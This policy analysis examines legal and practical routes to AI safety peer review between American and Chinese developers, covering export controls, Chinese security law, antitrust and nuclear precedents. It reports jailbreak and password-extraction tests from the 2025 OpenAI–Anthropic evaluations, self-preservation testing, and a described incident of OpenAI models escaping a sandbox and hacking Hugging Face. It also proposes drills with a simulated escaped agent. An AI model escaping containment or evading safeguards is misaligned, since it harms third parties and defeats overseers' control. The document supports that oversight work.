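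### The November 2026 rule on remote computing

For years BIS mostly did not regulate remote computing. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. Under that opinion, a company that let foreigners use its computers over a network was not exporting anything to them. Letting them use software on an American server was not an export either, as long as they could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

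BIS qualified this position in May 2025. Its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* warned that access to advanced chips for training models could help Chinese military intelligence or weapons programmes. A supplier who knew of such a use might need a licence.

The November 2026 rule goes further because it applies even without a military connection. It requires a licence to export advanced chips to a data centre if the exporter knows that the centre will supply a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo. A centre that later starts supplying such companies also needs a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of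 chip speed. Linked data centres count together towards this threshold.

An Nvidia H100 chip scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 of them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so two standard servers with 16 chips between them could run the model for a test, using roughly 2% of the threshold. A joint test could still push a data centre over the threshold if it already rents a lot of capacity to Chinese customers, because the threshold applies to the total.

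The rule also affects the choice of venue for a shared testing centre. Singapore would be an obvious neutral place, but exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips there, as they do for Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. An American developer could therefore equip the centre more easily than a jointly owned company, but Chinese participants might not consider that centre neutral.

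The rule applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, so it doesn't seem to cover chips already in the United States. The simplest arrangement for a first joint test is to run it on a few American servers and let the Chinese team send questions over a network.

The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. BIS's summary mentions no exemption for safety testing, but anyone can ask for one by commenting before 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) describes the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, and the Treasury also leads the American side of the AI dialogue with China. Treasury officials would therefore be well placed to decide whether joint testing deserves an exemption, and would find it hard to refuse on the grounds that chips are another department's responsibility.

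### Four cases

Suppose an American developer invites one engineer from DeepSeek, which was not on the Entity List in 2025, and one from Zhipu, which was. The table applies if neither company's status has changed since then, neither works for military intelligence, and the subject is not on the Commerce Control List.

| Activity | DeepSeek engineer | Zhipu engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing a published paper | No licence | No licence |
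| Receiving an unpublished evaluation method | No licence | Licence, unless an exclusion applies |
| Reading unpublished source code | No licence | Licence |
| Using borrowed computing power | No licence for a small test | Legally uncertain |

The American host may discuss everything in a published paper, but conversations rarely stay within it. If the Zhipu engineer asks which settings the researchers tried and abandoned, an answer could release unpublished technology to a company on the Entity List. The host could solve the legal problem by posting those details on its website before the meeting, but then everyone else could read them too. If it is unwilling to do that, its staff should politely decline to answer.

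An American developer can share drafts of an unpublished evaluation method without a licence, even with Zhipu, if the work is open research that both sides intend to publish and they have not agreed to let either company veto publication. If the American developer wants to keep the method secret, it has to determine whether the method is on the Commerce Control List. A way of checking whether test questions have leaked into training data is unlikely to be on the list, but a set of tools for testing whether a model can break into a network might well be. The controls on hacking technology exempt vulnerability reporting and responses to cyber incidents, so developers can share more when dealing with an actual attack than when comparing tests.

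A host releases source code when the visitor sees enough of it to learn something. Ten minutes at a colleague's desk could count, but a glimpse of a distant monitor would not. Giving the visitor a password also counts if the host knows it would lead to an unauthorised release. The DeepSeek engineer could lawfully read ordinary monitoring code, though any encryption functions in it might need separate treatment. Few hosts would want to show a visitor their code, but they could use a whiteboard to explain how the monitoring works. That would be commercially safer, but it would not remove the licence requirement for Zhipu, because speech can also release technology.

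Lending computing power to Zhipu is the hardest case. Under the old advisory opinions, remote use is not an export, so the Entity List would not apply to it. The November rule narrows those opinions without clearly overturning them, and Morrison Foerster's lawyers think some of BIS's current claims about earlier arrangements are open to dispute. A developer would be unwise to lend computing power to a listed company without asking BIS first.

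If the Chinese side lent the computers instead, American licence terms could still matter. One set of conditions for selling advanced chips to China, published in the Federal Register, requires the buyer to screen remote users and keep out prohibited parties. American guests would probably pass the screening, but Zhipu might not.

Sharing records of real incidents may also be restricted, because they often contain users' conversations. The Department of Justice's *Provisions Pertaining to Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data* (2024) restricts transactions that would give China bulk access to sensitive personal data. The threshold for health or financial data is 10,000 Americans, and the rule applies even if their names are removed. It mainly targets commercial dealings and might not apply to a free exchange, but a developer can avoid the question by rewriting the incident with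 invented users.

### What Chinese law forbids

A Chinese developer needs its own legal review, and the outcome will often be less predictable because several of the relevant laws depend on what counts as national security, which officials can interpret broadly.

China's Export Control Law of 2020, like the deemed-export rule, covers a Chinese company or citizen who provides a controlled item to a foreigner, even if nothing leaves the country. A separate catalogue lists technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In 2020 the government added some AI technologies to it, including speech recognition and personalised recommendations based on data analysis. To export a restricted technology, a company must obtain a letter of intent from the commerce authorities before it begins substantive negotiations, and a licence once it has a contract. The Chinese host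 should therefore check the agenda against the catalogue before the engineers discuss details.

Chinese data law is easier to work with. Companies need a security assessment before sending "important data" abroad, and they face limits on exporting personal information. But rules issued in March 2024 exempt data produced through international academic cooperation if it contains neither. Results from tests that use invented questions should qualify. The Data Security Law also forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without approval from Chinese authorities, so a Chinese developer may reasonably ask what visiting American reviewers would do if a prosecutor or Congress demanded their notes.

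Under Chinese rules that took effect in September 2021, nobody in China may give details of an undisclosed software vulnerability to a foreign organisation other than the maker of the product. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product has to report it to the industry ministry within two days. If an American visitor told Alibaba about a flaw in Alibaba's software, the Chinese government would probably know within a week. This is another reason to discuss flaws only after the developer has fixed them. The reporting rule should worry the Americans more than the Chinese if the same flaw exists in American products.

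China's state-secrets and counter-espionage laws carry the greatest personal risk. The state-secrets law, revised in 2024, now also protects "work secrets", official information that is not a state secret but could do harm if leaked. The counter-espionage law, revised in 2023, covers documents and data relating to national security and interests even if they are unclassified. In March 2023 Chinese police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American corporate-investigations company, and detained five local employees. A suspicious official could take an American engineer for a spy if the engineer made notes on how a leading Chinese laboratory guards its models. The host should obtain written approval for the programme, and the visitors should take away only documents on an agreed list.

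Chinese engineers may also find it hard to travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States, fearing that travellers might reveal confidential information or that Washington might detain an executive to use in negotiations. Anyone who went anyway was to report the plan beforehand and brief officials afterwards. The Information reported soon after that some DeepSeek employees had been required to hand in their passports. These were press reports about informal measures, which may have changed since. Before booking anything, an organiser should still ask the Chinese company whether its engineers can travel, and should consider holding the first meeting in China.

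### Antitrust

Competitors who discuss safety also risk antitrust liability. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The risk is greatest if they agree to delay a product or share their prices and plans.

On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The plaintiffs alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman thought safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption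 but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Comparing how two companies investigated past incidents should be fairly safe under antitrust law, because each remains free to release what it likes. An agreement that neither would release a model until both had passed the same test would be much riskier legally, even if it made the models safer. A lawyer should approve the agenda, sit in on the meetings and stop any discussion of prices, customers or future release dates. China has its own anti-monopoly law, so the Chinese company should do the same.

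### How nuclear law treats operational safety

American nuclear operators face similar restrictions, but the law treats operational safety as a separate purpose. Under Part 810 of the Energy Department's regulations, Americans need permission to help most foreign nuclear programmes, and the department has not given general permission for China. However, the regulations authorise operational-safety assistance to existing civilian reactors under international safeguards. Under the version adopted in 2015, the American company notifies the department, cites the safety standards its help will address, and can go ahead if the department approves in writing within 45 days. The regulations also exempt public information and the results of fundamental research.

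An American maintenance manager can thus ask for permission to advise a Chinese plant on safety without first proving that the advice has no other use. AI developers have no equivalent. If they want to share an unpublished method with a listed company to prevent accidents, they apply for the same kind of licence as someone selling it.

The nuclear authorisation does not cover all help to WANO members, as the prosecution of Allen Ho shows. Ho, a naturalised American engineer, recruited specialists in the United States to help China General Nuclear, a WANO member. Their work included a small reactor, advanced fuel assemblies and computer codes for analysing reactors. He did not have the Energy Department's permission. In April 2016 prosecutors charged Ho, his company and China General Nuclear. Ho pleaded guilty in January 2017, and a judge sentenced him that August to two years in prison. A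 manager at the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American utility, also pleaded guilty after supplying technical reports.

Ho's specialists were helping a company develop its technology, not advising it on how to run an existing plant safely. But the individual tasks might not have looked alarming to the people who did them, because an engineer who checks a computer code may well think of it as safety work. AI engineers could make the same mistake even more easily. Before they go, they need written limits on what they may discuss and someone to call when a host asks for a little more help.

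In October 2018 the Energy Department adopted a policy of presumptively refusing new Part 810 permissions involving China General Nuclear. In August 2019 the Commerce Department put the company and three related organisations on the Entity List, accusing them of seeking American nuclear technology for military use. The company remained in WANO. The Entity List does not apply to technology that the Energy Department alone controls, so the listing itself did not block operational-safety advice under that department's rules. But it limited how useful a visit could be, because a visiting team might also want to share ordinary maintenance software, which the Commerce Department's rules cover.

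Some safety contact with a listed company can therefore continue if the law provides another way to approve it. For Zhipu, the closest thing to this is BIS's exemption for technical standards.

### The exemption for technical standards

After the Commerce Department added Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, to its Entity List in 2019, American companies were unsure whether they could discuss technical details at standards meetings that Huawei attended. Some held back, which risked giving Huawei more influence over the standards. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with an exemption for standards work, which took broadly its present form in July 2024.

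Under the exemption, the regulations do not cover technology or software that a company releases to develop, revise or apply a standard, as long as the standard is published or the participants intend to publish it. The technology or software must also be EAR99 or under only the lightest controls, with exceptions for some encryption and satellite technology. The exemption counts guidelines for production methods and procedures for checking whether a product conforms as standards, and it does not require a formal standards body.

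This fits an AI safety exchange well. American developers could work with DeepSeek and Zhipu to write a common definition of an AI incident, or a procedure for checking that a safety test gives reliable results. They would have to publish the finished standard, but not everything they said while drafting it, so an engineer could describe in confidence an incident that the draft definition had failed to cover. Bucknall and colleagues rated written procedures the safest area for rivals to work on together.

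The exemption would not cover a full peer review. If the draft standard covered only the format of an incident report, a company that explained its entire monitoring system would have trouble arguing that it did so for the standard. Advanced chip technology and most controlled hacking tools would remain off limits. The restrictions on helping military intelligence would still apply, as would Chinese law.

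BIS could write a similar exemption for safety exchanges. It could keep the limit to lightly controlled technology and name the permitted purposes, such as analysing a past incident or comparing how companies organise their tests. This exemption would be harder to enforce. Officials can check a standards group's discussions against the document it eventually publishes, but a confidential visit produces no such document. Companies could use these visits to trade valuable methods while claiming to discuss safety.

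BIS could adopt a procedure modeled on Part 810. A developer would notify BIS of the participants and subjects, and BIS would have a fixed time, perhaps the same 45 days, to approve them before the exchange could go ahead. Officials would have a record to check, and the engineers could still speak in confidence. BIS is unlikely to offer this soon, because approving a visit from a company it had accused of helping the Chinese army would be politically risky. Developers can already meet under the standards exemption, and a few uneventful meetings would strengthen their case for broader permission.

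## Running a first exchange and judging whether it worked

The closest AI developers have come to peer review was in June and July 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. The two companies reportedly failed to conclude a formal testing agreement the following year, even though they share a language, a legal system and a home city. An American and a Chinese developer attempting a first exchange would have none of these in common.

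### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In its half of the exercise, OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API, which lets customers send questions to a model from their own software, and compared them with four OpenAI models. Both companies relaxed some model safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. The models were already on sale, so neither company had to show the other its weights or offices.

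The researchers hid a password in a model's instructions and tried to trick it into revealing the password. Both Claude models and OpenAI's o3 had perfect scores on one set of tricks. In another case, Opus 4 recognised the trick and said it would not repeat the instructions, but quoted the password while explaining why. The Claude models were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. In tests for made-up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up.

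Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation and willingness to help people misuse them, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* reports that no model was egregiously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved better than Opus 4 in most respects, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than comparable Claude models to cooperate with harmful requests.

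Each company thus published some results that favoured its competitor, a fairly good sign that the tests were honest. The tests revealed less that was new. OpenAI said the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its own research priorities, although it valued some unusual scenarios it had not focused on itself. OpenAI had already launched a newer model, GPT-5, by the time the reports came out on 27 August.

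The comparison also had technical flaws that a US–Chinese test would share. OpenAI's testers had developed some of the prompts by attacking OpenAI's own models, so Claude may have looked strong partly because the prompts missed its weak points. OpenAI left out some tests because the two companies structure a model's instructions differently. An automatic grader made enough mistakes to distort one of the jailbreak results. OpenAI concluded that more standard testing tools would make the next round easier.

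The companies examined each other's models, not each other's working practices, so none of this was peer review in WANO's sense. An American developer is also very unlikely to relax its safeguards for a Chinese company that the US government accuses of distillation. In a first US–Chinese test, each company would therefore have to test its own models.

### The agreement OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign

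In 2026 the two companies came close to a more formal arrangement, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. A Chinese summary of that story, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives the proposed terms. A legally binding agreement would have let each company test the other's commercial models, but not its unreleased ones, through an API. Both companies promised not to keep the other's data. The main change from 2025 was the contract, since the access was much the same.

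OpenAI and Anthropic abandoned the deal, and the reason is not public. One of the guesses in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) is that letting a rival look for a model's weak points reveals too much, and that the rival could use the model's answers for distillation. This explanation is not very convincing, because both companies already sold similar access to the public and the draft agreement covered data retention.

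Ehsan's other guess is liability. If a rival warns a company in writing that its model is dangerous and the company releases the model anyway, an injured customer can use the warning in court. Elon Musk, who favours such reviews, has said that the liability would be "enormous". That could well worry a company's lawyers, although OpenAI and Anthropic published a similar written record in 2025. The organisers of a US–Chinese exchange could ask both companies what went wrong, and might get an answer in confidence.

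Ehsan thinks voluntary testing is unstable because the first company to accept it ends up with incriminating documents that its competitors don't have. A rule covering every developer would solve this within one country. No such rule covers both American and Chinese developers, so a first exchange should produce as few incriminating documents as possible. Participants can limit them by discussing faults that the host has already repaired and by giving no opinion on whether a company should release a model.

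OpenAI and Anthropic kept talking. In mid-September OpenAI said it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). 凤凰网's *OpenAI、Anthropic、谷歌Deepmind展开合作，共同研究AI安全措施* (2026), a Chinese account of the same Bloomberg story, adds that the contacts had lasted several weeks. OpenAI's head of global policy compared the work to airlines helping one another with safety. These companies seem to find it easier to talk than to sign a contract, and an American and a Chinese company probably would too.

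The lightest format is a telephone call. In July Musk suggested that the leading AI companies hold one every few weeks to discuss safety and security (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). By September he was also calling for cooperation between American and Chinese laboratories (Ruberry, 2026, *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs*). With regular calls, engineers would at least know whom to ring in an emergency, but a suspicious government would have nothing to check.

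### Choosing a convenor

Somebody has to send the invitations, keep the documents and settle arguments about the agenda. The two governments could do it, or leave it to a third country, an industry body or a scientific academy.

The governments have to permit the exchange, whoever convenes it. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, stressed at an October panel how much a "green light from the top" matters in China, even for a modest start, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). But the governments are not well equipped to run the exchange themselves. Asia Society argues that in both countries the people who know how to test models are not the ones with authority.

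The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has no power over model releases and depends on voluntary agreements with developers. In April 2026 the White House forced out the centre's new director after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its evaluations. An executive order that month set up a classified benchmark for hacking ability, which American officials could hardly share with Chinese officials. China has several agencies with an interest in AI, but Asia Society finds that none has clear power to evaluate the risks of frontier models.

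A third country such as Singapore could provide a neutral meeting room and keep sealed documents out of reach of the US Congress and the Chinese security services. But the United States and China are both much larger trading partners and could put pressure on it. This option makes most sense if the two governments will permit an exchange but neither will let the other's institutions organise it.

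The nuclear operators chose an industry body, and AI developers may eventually need one. But even after Chernobyl, the operators took three years to found WANO. The existing AI body, the Frontier Model Forum, would be a bad choice because it would be inviting Chinese companies to an exchange while some of its members investigate them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded it in 2023, and according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), the first three now use it to share information about Chinese attempts to copy their models.

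A pair of scientific academies, such as the US National Academy of Engineering and the Chinese Academy of Engineering, looks best placed to run a first exchange. They do not sell AI models, and they would still be there after a change of president. Neither could speak for its government or order a company to take part, but a non-binding exchange does not require those powers. They would have to borrow technical staff, because few academy employees have experience stopping a misbehaving AI agent. The Chinese academy answers to the state, so American officials should assume that Beijing can read anything it holds.

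### People, place and readers

Georgia Power sent Smolensk the managers whose jobs matched those of their hosts, and AI companies could do the same. A delegation of six might include the four people who run incident response, agent monitoring, containment and evaluations, a manager with the power to delay a release, and an interpreter who knows the technical vocabulary. The delegation needs the manager because the engineers may agree on an improvement that their own company won't pay for.

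Each government could also send one technical observer to the discussions of test results. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, quote Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, who thinks the big question is whether the two governments will use their incident channel effectively. They also point out that the private sector has no part in the channel. An observer would at least learn who at a company can explain an incident. But observers should stay out of interviews with the host's staff, who would say less in front of an official from either country.

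The first meetings need only documents, so they can be held by video or in a neutral city. A visit has to happen where the host's staff work, because a remote one would have the same weakness as the Tianwan review. It would be sensible to hold the first visit in China, since Chinese engineers may find it hard to travel, and to set the date of the return visit before anyone leaves.

Deciding who reads the report is the hardest of these choices. If only the host reads it, as with WANO, staff will speak freely but neither government will learn anything. If the visitors publish everything, the host's lawyers will probably stop the visit. American developers are already wary of much friendlier reviewers. Anthropic and OpenAI have both sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish because they fear losing trade secrets, according to an October report (Stan, 2026, *AI labs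 sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

One solution is to write two documents. The visitors would give the full report only to the host. Both governments would receive a two-page document answering questions the companies had agreed on before the visit, such as whether the visitors chose whom to interview and whether they saw records of a real shutdown. The host could correct facts and remove secrets from the shorter document but not delete an answer. If the companies disagreed, it would include both versions.

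Staff would still know that a summary was going to the governments, and some would speak more carefully. The questions should therefore cover procedures and never individuals. The host should assume that the visitors will tell their own government more than the two pages contain.

### Planning for a political shock

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan stopped one set of exchanges, and the Cox Report stopped another. An AI exchange could easily face a similar shock within a year. The Commerce Department could put the Chinese company on the Entity List, the trade truce could fail, or American agencies could make a new accusation of distillation. Lim and Kok report that China called the September accusation "groundless".

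The two sides can agree beforehand which activities each kind of trouble would interrupt. Visits should stop as soon as either government asks. Written correspondence about repaired incidents could continue unless a government forbids it or the law changes, because it requires no travel and embarrasses nobody. After a 90-day pause, the academies would have to meet and either set a new date or announce that the exchange was over. This rule prevents a pause from becoming permanent because neither side wants to make contact first.

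Both companies also need named contacts with deputies, and should call them once a month to check that somebody answers. Direct lines between the American and Chinese governments have a patchy record. Lim and Kok cite one example from 1999, when American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. A monthly call between engineers would quickly show if one side had stopped answering, though it would not have fixed the problem in 1999.

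The academies should keep a complete list of what each side handed over, and both companies' lawyers should approve it at the time. If a congressional committee later claims that the exchange leaked secrets, the American company can show what it shared, and the Chinese company can do the same if it faces accusations at home.

### An illustrative design in three stages

The following illustrative design is for an exchange between one American company and one Chinese company that is not on the Entity List. It assumes that both governments have given permission and that lawyers in both countries have cleared each stage. The exchange could stop after any stage and still have produced something useful.

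The first stage uses written incident reports. The companies begin by writing a common form that covers what happened, when it started, when staff first noticed, who had the authority to stop it, how long stopping it took, whether the records were good enough to reconstruct events, and what the company changed.

The two companies can test the form on a public case without revealing anything. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models broke out of an offline test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face through a previously unknown flaw. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not notice for several days. Both companies would fill in the form for this incident from published accounts and compare the results. If they disagreed about when the incident began or how serious it was, the governments would probably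 disagree too, and the form would need more work.

Each company then sends three reports on its own repaired incidents and answers written questions, and the two companies discuss the reports for two days. This resembles what Chan calls "selective sharing", in which the two countries start with limited information about incidents and then share more. The companies would publish the blank form as a draft standard, which should help with American export law. A standard is also more realistic than a treaty for now. James Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, told the same Brookings panel that arms control was the wrong framework for AI now and that he preferred standards, principles and guidelines.

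In the second stage, each company would run the same test on its own model. The password test from 2025 would be a good choice because it is harmless, works in both languages, and measures whether a model keeps to its instructions when somebody tries to talk it out of them, which matters to safety. Several models had perfect scores in 2025, so the companies would need harder tricks.

Each company would write half of the prompts, which avoids the bias in OpenAI's set. They would agree on the format of the instructions and on whether the model may reason before answering, since these choices changed some of the 2025 results. People would check a sample of the automatic grader's decisions. An academy would keep a quarter of the prompts sealed until the day of the test. A model trained on the known prompts would probably do noticeably worse on the sealed ones.

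Each company runs the test on a model already on sale and reports how often the model gave the password away. A laboratory that both sides accept then repeats the test with new prompts of the same kind. If a company uses 1,000 prompts and reports a failure rate of 2%, chance alone would make the laboratory's result differ by more than about 1.2 percentage points only one time in twenty, so a result of 6% would need explaining. The margin grows with the failure rate and is about 2.6 points at 10%. A test of this size cannot reliably distinguish a model that fails 2% of the time from one that fails 3% of the time, so it is unsuitable for ranking the companies.

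In the third stage, each side hosts six visitors from the other, who spend five days with the host's containment and incident-response staff. The visitors do not see weights or code, and they take away only documents on a list that both sides have approved.

On the first day, the host explains one of its stage-one incidents, which the visitors have picked. On the second and third days, the host's staff respond to a simulated escape by an AI agent on a mock computer system, much as a control-room crew works on a simulator during a WANO review. The visitors choose when the escape starts and watch how long the staff take to notice, whether anyone hesitates to halt the agent, and what happens if the manager in charge does not answer the phone.

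On the fourth day, the visitors interview staff they have drawn from the duty roster, without managers in the room. On the last day, both sides go over the facts, and the visitors present their main findings to the host's chief executive. Two of the visitors return after six months to see what has changed.

The visitors could also discuss how to build sandboxes (isolated testing environments) that really constrain the models inside them, a question Sheehan raised at the Brookings panel. OpenAI's sandbox failed in July.

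The table gives a rough estimate of the staff time.

| Stage | Main work for each company | Person-days per company | Both companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Writing and clearing three reports (18), reading the other side's and answering questions (12), two-day discussion for five people (10) | 40 | 80 |
| Two | Agreeing the test (30), running it (15), writing up and clearing the results (10), two-day discussion for five people (10) | 65 | 130 |
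| Three | As visitor: preparation (18), visit (30), report (6), follow-up (4). As host: preparation and clearance (20), visit (30), follow-up (4) | 112 | 224 |
| Total | | 217 | 434 |

The 27-person WANO team spent two weeks reviewing the Kursk plant, or 378 person-days, not counting preparation or the host's time. The AI visitors would spend 60 person-days on site over both visits, about a sixth as much, but would cover only two subjects. If a team of 27 covered 12 areas in two weeks, as the reviewers did at Novovoronezh, it would spend about 32 person-days on each, compared with 15 per subject at each AI company. Each company would therefore get a narrower and somewhat shallower review than a nuclear plant does.

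In total, each company would give up about a year of one employee's working time, plus its share of the interpreters and the academies' staff. Frontier developers can easily spare this. A company that refuses is more likely to be worried about secrets, lawyers or its government than about the time.

### Signs that the exchange is failing

The delegation list is the earliest warning of trouble, because the mismatch between diplomats and technical experts at Geneva could easily recur. If a company replaces its head of incident response with a vice-president for government relations, the other side should ask why, and postpone the meeting if the answer is poor. A late change of one name may only mean that someone did not get a visa.

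Showpieces are harder to spot, because every host prepares for a visit. The organisers can watch how the host responds when visitors ask for something that is not on the programme. A host may have good reasons to refuse a particular document, but one that refuses every such request is showing visitors only what it chose in advance. It is also suspicious if all three of a company's incident reports describe staff who noticed the problem within minutes and did everything right.

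A third way to fail is to write good findings and forget them. Each finding should have an owner and a deadline. If the host keeps postponing the six-month return visit, the visitors can assume that little has been done about the findings.

The governments can also undermine the exchange by leaving their alert thresholds undefined. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the incident channel would need designated contacts, emergency procedures and a way of classifying incidents. The companies could offer a first draft of the thresholds, based on the stage-one form. The draft might require an alert whenever an agent gains unauthorised access to a computer in the other country, or when the developer cannot yet rule that out. If officials have not adopted any threshold six months later, engineers may be practising for alerts that nobody will send.

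### Measures that governments could check

The measures below use evidence that a government could examine without seeing a company's secrets, and the pass marks are suggestions. Officials should not judge the exchange by the number of meetings or the warmth of the joint statement. The number of incidents a company reports is also a poor measure, because it might rise after a successful visit as staff notice more.

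| Question | Evidence | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Did the right people take part? | Job titles on the delegation lists | At least four of the six do technical safety work |
| Were the test results honest? | The outside laboratory's repeat test | Within the margin expected by chance |
| Did the hosts change anything? | The returning visitors' count of improvements in place | Two-thirds after six months |
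| Would a warning arrive in time? | A timed, unannounced drill | The other government hears within 24 hours of the first sign of trouble |
| Did officials learn anything? | Sealed forecasts before and after the visit | Smaller errors afterwards |

The drill has to start inside a company, because most of the delay may be there. Suppose a developer takes 72 hours to notice an escaped agent and 24 more to tell its government, which takes another 12 to decide to call its rival. The warning arrives 108 hours after the escape. Officials who worked only on the hotline between Washington and Beijing would be improving the fastest part of this process. Halving the government's delay would save 6 hours, while halving the developer's detection time would save 36.

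The forecasts are the only direct measure of reassurance. Before the visit, ten officials in each government would write down the probability that the host will notice a simulated escape within a day. They would forecast again after reading the two-page summary, before the host undergoes the drill. An academy would keep the answers sealed and score them by squaring the difference between each forecast and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. If an official moved from 0.4 to 0.8 and the host noticed in time, the error would fall from 0.36 to 0.04. If the host did not, the error would rise from 0.16 to 0.64, meaning the visit had falsely reassured the official.

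A few drills would not prove much statistically, but this method usefully counts justified alarm as a success. If American visitors find that a Chinese company could not stop its own agents, officials in Washington ought to become more worried, and they will have learned something true from the exchange. The Chinese company would then have a strong reason to fix the problem before the visitors came back.

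The organisers should write down before the first meeting which results would end the exchange. People who have spent a year on it will want to continue, and both governments may prefer a useless exchange to the embarrassment of ending it. A reasonable rule would be to stop if a company fails the repeat test without a good explanation, or if it has made none of the promised improvements by the time the visitors return.
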